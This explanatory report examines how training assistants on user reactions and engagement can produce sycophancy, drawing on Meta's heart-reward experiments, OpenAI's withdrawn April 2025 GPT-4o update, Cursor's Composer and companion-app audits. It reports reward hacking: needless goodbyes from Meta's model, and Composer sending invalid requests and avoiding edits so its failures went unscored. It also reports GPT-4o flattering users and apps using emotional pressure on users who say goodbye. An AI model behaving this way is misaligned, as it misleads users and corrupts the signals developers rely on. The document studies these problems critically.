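Studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Even models fresh from pre-training shifted towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave in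 more often. The tendency to give in was already present after the imitation stage, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that when a user objected, OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3 points in the same model, using different questions and objections, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

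The increase came from the model that wrote many of the preferred answers, not from examples that rewarded flattery. For about half of the data, OLMo's developers had used a large model to write all the preferred answers and a very small one to write all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 picked up this habit even though almost none of the data involved a user objecting. The preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones, and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one just 11% of the time.

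To confirm the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained a model on this part of the data alone, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training with KTO, which learns from thumbs-style labels, raised sycophancy at least as much as the original method. Removing 60,000 suspicious examples didn't help, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

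A developer therefore can't rule out a rise in sycophancy by checking that the highly rated answers don't flatter anyone. This route may matter less for thumbs ratings, since users mostly rate answers from one assistant rather than from a strong and a weak model. It could matter more if a developer pooled ratings of several versions and users preferred the most capable one, which was also the most sycophantic.

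These stage-by-stage comparisons reveal little about human raters. According to Blank and colleagues, an AI judge chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3 and for about half of OLMo 3's data, and nearly all the rest were chosen by a rule that always prefers the large model's answer. If such training adds little sycophancy, that may be because the preferred answers weren't chosen by people who like flattery.

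## What Meta and OpenAI found when they trained on user reactions

Meta trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions, then compared them in live use. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes, when training an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days.

### Why Meta chose hearts

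Meta AI collects hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction. To check the last requirement, they estimated how new users' first-day reactions were related to their odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much each person had used the assistant on the first day. The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving.

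| Ten-point rise in the first-day rate of | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

If 40% of new users normally stay, raising the odds by 8% brings that share to about 42%. A ten-point rise is also enormous for a reaction that users give to about one message in a thousand.

These figures are only correlations. People who already like the assistant probably leave more hearts and also come back more often, so getting someone to leave an extra heart won't necessarily make them return.

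Hearts had only a slight advantage over thumbs-up, but Han and colleagues also chose them because they tended to accompany encouraging, positive answers. This was an early hint that a model trained on hearts would learn to give such answers.

### How well the reward model predicted hearts

The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It took up to ten turns of a conversation as input and estimated the chance that the latest answer would get a heart. It was trained on a million examples, in which a missing heart counted as a "no".

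Han and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 later conversations. It scored an answer that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't 85% of the time. Its scores were almost no higher for long answers.

It was also good at comparing whole versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions each answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. The correlation between these averages and the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests was 0.95. Because of this result, they propose screening new versions this way before release, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

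Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts, and a prediction can fail once a model is trained to optimize it. The prediction held up fairly well in the two versions that Meta later trained on hearts. The average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both shortfalls are within the margin of error.

However, a model that predicts hearts accurately also reproduces the flaws of hearts as a measure of quality. This model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, even though users left hearts on factual answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

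The model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when an assistant refuses their request. Filtering out these examples barely helped, so Han and colleagues kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

### Three versions of one assistant

Meta then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, varying only the weight on hearts. All three learned from two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that Meta had built from annotators' comparisons.

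| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

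The change in hearts comes from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues estimate the moderate version's gain at between 0.7% and 18.7%.

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because their calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many prompts and leave several hearts. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance. A 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance, though it amounts to fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

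Meta reports that helpfulness dropped by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would not change how the model ranks responses, but it would shrink the 16% loss to about 2%.

The difference between two scores is more meaningful than either score alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which Meta used to train the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. These estimates are rough because an average gap can hide large differences between prompts, but they suggest a modest loss in helpfulness for the aggressive version and a very small one for the moderate version.

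Safety became slightly worse in both versions. That fits the reward model's tendency to score refusals low, but tripling the weight on hearts did not reduce safety further.

### Why goodbyes scored well

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that has gone well, which is also when an assistant says goodbye. The reward model learned that the two go together, even though the farewell didn't necessarily earn the heart. The assistant could then score higher by adding a farewell, even if the conversation hadn't gone well.

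The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at absurd moments. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye in every reply. In another case, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question keeps a conversation open and hearts tend to come at the end.

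This is reward hacking, but it explains little of the 28% gain. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If those messages were still twice as likely as others to get a heart, they would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%, and unwanted goodbyes probably got hearts less often than that.

A change in tone is a more likely explanation for the rest. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The number of hearts grew most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Whether this was an improvement depends on what the cheerfulness replaced. A warmer reply to a thank-you message does no harm, but a cheerful reply to someone describing a bad day may be less useful if it replaces a question about what happened.

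Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only in the aggressive version, and they describe the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking. But "bye" had already become nearly three times as common in the moderate version, so the same behavior was developing there.

The training setup made the problem worse because each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts. On the prompts used for hearts, a needless farewell therefore lost no points for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. The model could then still earn that reward for saying goodbye to someone who is leaving, but not to someone who has just said hello.

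### Meta's case for the method

Han and colleagues favour hearts partly because the guidelines annotators follow may not match what users want. Reactions come directly from the people who use the product, and recommendation systems have long learned from similar signals, such as clicks and likes.

Meta's researchers present hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction, not an exact measure, and say developers can combine them with other goals. Predicted hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, so the two rewards didn't conflict most of the time. When they did, the developer could try several weights and pick one that brought more hearts with little loss of helpfulness.

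This is a fair argument for giving hearts a small weight, at least for improving an assistant's tone. But choosing the weight requires another measure of quality. The aggressive version looked better on hearts alone, and Meta could see its drawbacks only because it also had scores from annotators' comparisons and people reading the answers.

Meta also chose hearts partly because they were linked to users staying, but the A/B test results cover hearts, not whether more users stayed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking might please users at first but harm engagement later.

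### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to it by the following spring. It published a detailed account of the fifth update a week after releasing it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

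| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases a version that employees call GG |
| By late April | A candidate called HH does best in A/B tests, but some expert testers have doubts |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI gives HH to all users |
| 26–27 April | Users complain of absurd flattery, and late on Sunday OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
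| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

Besides complimenting users, HH also, OpenAI says, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

HH combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

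### How much of the flattery came from thumbs ratings

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they could still have favored flattery. Suppose, for example, that training scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1.

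In this example, thumbs ratings don't have a definite share of the blame, because the frank answer would have won without any one of the changes, including the ratings.

The published accounts emphasize different causes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the week of the rollback, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The account of 2 May attributes the problem to the combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH found a single cause, which was that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

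Some of the sycophancy came before HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included GG. OpenAI describes the thumbs signal in HH as an additional one, so that signal can't easily explain GG's behaviour. But in the short statement, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so an earlier version may have learned from them in some other way.

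A model can also become flattering without any thumbs ratings, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested small open models before preference training.

Thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem in HH, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Measuring their effect would require training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, as Meta did with hearts. OpenAI does not report such a comparison in either of its accounts.

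### Why OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release

OpenAI's pre-release tests of HH included offline tests on fixed sets of prompts. These covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results looked good. None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but the users a model flatters are usually asking for ordinary help.

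Four employees said that people in the A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. But the tests counted thumbs ratings, which were also used to train HH. If thumbs ratings favour flattery, both the training and the test will favour it, so a good result shows that the training worked but not that the ratings were a sound target.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI says that these testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

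Two things may explain why test users liked a model that the public ridiculed within two days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if even one in a thousand disliked the update, there would be half a million potential critics. People in the A/B test also mostly rated or compared single answers, and a compliment that is pleasant once may become irritating by the tenth time. In its short statement, OpenAI said it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which supports the second explanation.

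OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when training on feedback.

The rollback did not restore a frank assistant. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the stakes can be high when a chatbot validates whatever a user believes, but not that training on thumbs ratings caused any of the crises.

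### Opposite symptoms

Each model did well on the measure its company had optimized or relied on. Meta's aggressive version received more hearts, and OpenAI's HH won its A/B tests. Meta learned of its version's problems from annotators' comparisons and from reading answers, and OpenAI's expert testers warned it about HH. Neither company could have found these problems from the same users' ratings.

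Meta's model tried to end conversations, whereas OpenAI's testers had almost the opposite complaint about HH, that it was too eager to continue them. If thumbs ratings were partly responsible for HH's behaviour, then training on reactions produces different faults in different products, because it exaggerates whatever tends to accompany the reaction in each one. On Meta AI, that happened to include goodbyes. Developers therefore need to test for other faults as well as flattery.

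Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because Meta varied only the weight on hearts. OpenAI's case is more useful for understanding how a biased measure can get through a large company's checks.

Removing thumbs ratings from training would not have removed their influence on OpenAI's models. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that an A/B test works like a step of training, because the company keeps a change if the measure improves and discards it otherwise. This selection pressure is weaker than that of training, since OpenAI chose among a handful of finished versions rather than huge numbers of individual answers, but it adds to any pressure from training. Meta's proposal to screen new versions by predicted hearts would have the same effect.

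### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI restored the old model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier. In a notice quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The poster complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before.

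In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that feedback from GPT-4o's fans had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

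The 0.1% figure counts only people who deliberately selected an old model, so it doesn't show how many would have preferred its style. The protests aren't a reliable guide to general opinion either, because the users who complained loudest about the flattery in April and the loss of warmth in August were self-selected, like people who leave reviews.

The protests do show that knowing about the problem did not put everyone off. By August OpenAI had publicly called GPT-4o's behaviour sycophantic, and some people still wanted it. Similarly, in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels only slightly lowered people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot.

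### Sycophancy tests after GPT-4o

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores for answers to realistic conversations, where lower is better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

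OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This directly targets a bias towards flattery, but it makes a similar score less reliable as a test. A model could learn to avoid the obvious compliments that a grader recognizes while still agreeing too easily. The figures from real conversations are more reassuring than those from fixed prompts, though they would be unreliable in the same way if OpenAI used the same kind of grader for both.

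In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) made a broader comparison, using 596 prompts to test how well OpenAI's models follow its written rules, which cover honesty and tone among many other things. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, the two GPT-5 models 82% and 89%, and two later models 84% and 87%. They point out that the rules changed after the older models were trained, which favours the newer ones. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, and it may have scored answers like its own too highly.

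Later releases put more emphasis on emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, includes long simulated conversations that test whether a model encourages users to rely on it emotionally. In these deliberately difficult tests, the new default model for paying users gave acceptable answers 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two results comparable. The card has no separate section on sycophancy, but OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says the same model offers a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful.

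### What developers now say about training on feedback

OpenAI has not given up training on user reactions. Even in its account of the failed update, it called the thumbs signal "often useful". GPT-5 launched with a router that decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including which answers users preferred and when they switched models.

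More recent documents are less specific. The GPT-5.6 card says only that training data includes information that users "provide or generate". The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention user ratings, though the card says the model should not encourage dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Neither these documents nor OpenAI's and Anthropic's data policies say whether a thumbs-up is currently used as a reward in training, or how much weight it has.

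OpenAI does describe using feedback in tests. For GPT-5.6, it collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, then checked whether the new models made errors on the same prompts. The main model reduced the error rate by roughly 60% and a smaller one by about 30%. Part of the improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations, because a set built from older models' mistakes puts those models at a disadvantage. Still, this is a relatively safe use of feedback, because the user only has to point out a possible error and a separate grader with web access checks the facts.

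The company behind the coding tool Cursor has been much more open about using feedback as a reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turned users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and could release a new version every five hours. It tested each version before release. In an A/B test, the code Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

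Composer also learned to cheat in two ways, both by avoiding a rating. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a correctly formatted request to another program. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid requests, so Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

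With these tricks, the model created its own selection bias. A seller can only try to influence which purchases customers review, but Composer could directly control which of its attempts received a score, and it kept its likely failures out of the data. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken requests as failures, much as Nosko and Tadelis counted silence against eBay sellers. Cursor noticed the second because the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

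Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from an artificial test, because people trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is easier to meet in programming than in personal advice. A programmer can run the code and often discovers within minutes that it doesn't work, whereas someone told they were right to leave their partner may never find out that the advice was bad. Even in programming, Composer's feedback usually arrived within an hour, so a fault that appeared a month later would not have affected the reward.

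## Engagement and return visits as measures of quality

Engagement measures, such as session length, messages sent and return visits, track how much people use a product. Unlike Cursor's feedback, they can cover weeks or months. Developers can also record them for every user, including the great majority who never click thumbs up or down, so they avoid much of the selection bias in ratings. But people may use a product more without liking it more or being any better off.

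### Approval, use and benefit

Approval, use and benefit often rise together, but each can change without the others:

| Case | Approves | Uses it more | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer fixes a printer, and the user needs no help for a month | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant praises a café plan that will lose money, and the user returns daily to work on it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant bluntly tells a user to have a mole examined, and the user closes the app and sees a doctor | No | No | Yes |
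| A language tutor sets tedious daily drills, and the learner improves | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot won't accept a goodbye, and the user stays to argue | No | Yes | No |

The printer problem is the most awkward case for an assistant because a good answer ends the session. Suppose one assistant fixes a problem on 90% of attempts, another fixes it on 50%, and users keep trying until it is fixed. The better assistant needs 1.1 answers on average and the worse one needs 2, so the worse one's sessions are 80% longer.

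### How use affects ratings

Engagement also affects the ratings, since people who leave stop rating. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant and 600 of them like it. A month later, 540 of those 600 still use it, along with 100 of the other 400. If everyone who remains gives an honest rating, approval rises from 60% to 84% without anyone changing their mind.

Among users who stay, heavy users supply more of the data. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of ChatGPT in which participants' average use ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. If 90 light users send 10 messages a week and 10 heavy users send 200, and everyone rates the same share of answers, the heavy users provide 69% of the ratings. A model trained on those ratings would mostly learn what heavy users like.

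A developer can also bring engagement into training through the signal it chooses. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted which users would stay. Han and colleagues warn that retention itself is much harder to predict from individual answers, which gives developers a reason to train on a quicker substitute. Hearts then serve as a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for satisfaction. This chain can be weaker than it looks. If retention has a correlation of 0.5 with both hearts and benefit, the correlation between hearts and benefit could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

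### A model of impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why a platform that wants to please its users can go wrong by giving them more of whatever they consume. In its example, a guest eats a whole bowl of crisps but may not want the host to refill it.

In their model, a user goes through items such as posts or videos one at a time. After each item, the user's considered self wants to continue with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of those items is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the considered self has had enough, the impulsive self still reaches for the next item with probability p. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. For a user who visits, the averages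 are therefore:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self decides not to visit at all. With v = 3 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
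| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Hardest | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third, although the user gains three times as much in the second. If it keeps making content harder to put down, sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quits. Sessions in this example peak at 15 items, when the user's benefit reaches zero.

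Kleinberg and colleagues allow that content that is hard to put down may also be worth more, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. They argue that a platform needs information other than engagement to know whether this is happening.

Return visits provide some information about what users value on reflection, because returning is a deliberate choice. But users will keep returning whether the benefit is large or small, as long as there is one. Retention can therefore reveal that people regret using a product, but it can't distinguish a good product from one that is barely worthwhile.

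This result assumes that people can accurately judge what a visit is worth and that they don't open the app on impulse. The model also assumes that past use doesn't change how much people want or enjoy later use, as it does in addiction. These assumptions seem reasonable for someone who asks an assistant about spreadsheets, but less so for someone who talks to an AI companion every night.

Unlike feeds, chatbots also require users to write the next message, which gives them more time to reconsider. However, a chatbot can tempt them to continue by ending each answer with a question or an offer.

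### What Twitter users said they wanted

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted what this algorithm chose. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

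Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. The algorithm's tweets also expressed considerably more anger. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, especially in politics.

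Asking users what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the anger decreased, but so did the number of tweets from the user's political opponents. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and a platform with more might find civil tweets from the other side. The study also looked at a single point in time, so it can't show how either ranking would affect people over months.

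### Training a chatbot for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, published an early attempt to optimize a chatbot for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had an open model with 6 billion parameters write several replies, usually four, to each message. A small reward model then picked the one to send.

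The team compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, so it was trained to score the final reply of a conversation as a failure. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. The third predicted whether both would happen. New users talked to a chatbot with one of these reward models or with none, and the team checked how many were still active on day 30.

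| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Of the three versions, the one made by selecting replies that kept people talking had the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have picked it.

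Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer or come back are enjoying themselves, and they don't report any measure of wellbeing. That assumption is fairly reasonable for an entertainment app. With a general assistant, a user may leave because the last reply solved their problem, so treating that reply as a failure would penalize a good answer.

Conversation length also depends on things other than the replies. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Length also had little to do with top ratings. Chai's users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

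### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

A chatbot can also prolong a session by making it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model chat briefly with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of them, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz to 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

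The audit shows what the apps wrote but not why. Companies may have designed these replies, or training for engagement may have favoured them. On some apps, these replies may also come from the characters that users create. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its researchers had published a method for prolonging conversations, so such training may not explain the differences among the apps.

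De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got an ordinary goodbye in reply stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. People whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other kinds of pressure had smaller effects.

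Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to the chatbot's appeal, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. The tactics can therefore lengthen sessions while making future visits less likely, and a company that measured retention might notice. But needy and coercive replies drew the strongest reactions. A hook that merely arouses curiosity annoys fewer people, so it could waste users' time without a noticeable drop in retention.

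### Heavy use and wellbeing

Trials so far give little support for the idea that using a chatbot more makes people better off, so more use is not clearly a good sign. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time using it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting scores.

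The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long they used the chatbot, so some people may have used it more because they were lonely. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Longer use wasn't always a bad sign, either. People assigned an expressive voice used ChatGPT for 42% longer than those who typed, yet they were less dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time.

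A larger trial varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues changed an open model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned one version to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it every weekday for four weeks.

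In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness about conversations ending grew, and faster with the warm versions. The warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones and had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. They classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth accounts for only a small part of this, about 4 percentage points. Some of the rest may be ordinary fluctuation in people's answers. Participants talked to the chatbot on a set schedule, so the study measured how attached they felt, not whether they would have come back on their own.

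The shrinking gap is the more useful result for a developer, because an A/B test lasting a few days would detect a warm assistant's early appeal but miss how much of it wore off.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that participants rated conversations with a flattering chatbot as more helpful than those with a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, so neither their ratings of the chatbot nor their social habits would have revealed the change.

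Opinions also shift with familiarity. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalization to change how close, competent and useful the chatbot seemed. A developer who added personalization for everyone and then tracked these scores could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for an effect of personalization.

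Still, someone who returns to a chatbot for comfort may be getting it. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, more than YouTube videos did and about as much as talking with a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a human peer helped more than texting with an AI companion. So a chatbot's value to a lonely person depends partly on what it replaces.

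### When a return visit is informative

On eBay, return visits revealed bad sellers whom ratings had missed. A buyer who received a broken camera knew it was broken and could easily shop elsewhere, so not coming back was a considered judgement.

Some uses of AI assistants are similar. A programmer whose code doesn't run can try a competitor's assistant the same afternoon. If programmers keep coming back under those conditions, the assistant is probably useful to them. The evidence is weaker if their employer chose the tool, or if switching would mean losing months of saved context.

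The reason a user returns matters too. Someone who comes back with a new problem was probably satisfied with the last answer, whereas someone who comes back an hour later with the same problem probably wasn't. Measuring quality by number of visits counts both as successes. It also counts a user who only needs help with a yearly tax return as a failure, even if the help was good.

Return visits are much less informative when the harm is delayed or hard to notice. The café owner may consult the assistant every day while planning the opening, months before the losses begin, and this would count as a success in a 30-day retention figure. Williams and colleagues list such short-sightedness among the reasons that user feedback can reward harmful behaviour. Some users may even return because the assistant has confirmed false beliefs that nobody else agrees with.

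Habit and attachment can bring users back even when they know the assistant isn't helping, so a developer can't use retention to tell these users from satisfied ones. The developer could learn more by asking users whether they are glad they used the assistant, or by randomly giving some of them a less engaging version and comparing how the two groups are doing months later.

### What developers say they optimize for

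In a 2023 paper, Chai openly described retention as the overall measure that companies often aim to optimize. Larger developers tend to describe their goals differently. Han and colleagues say the true objective at Meta's scale is to deliver "utility, delight, and trust" to users. But they also advise developers to pick training signals that reflect "user retention or engagement", which they treat as measures of satisfaction.

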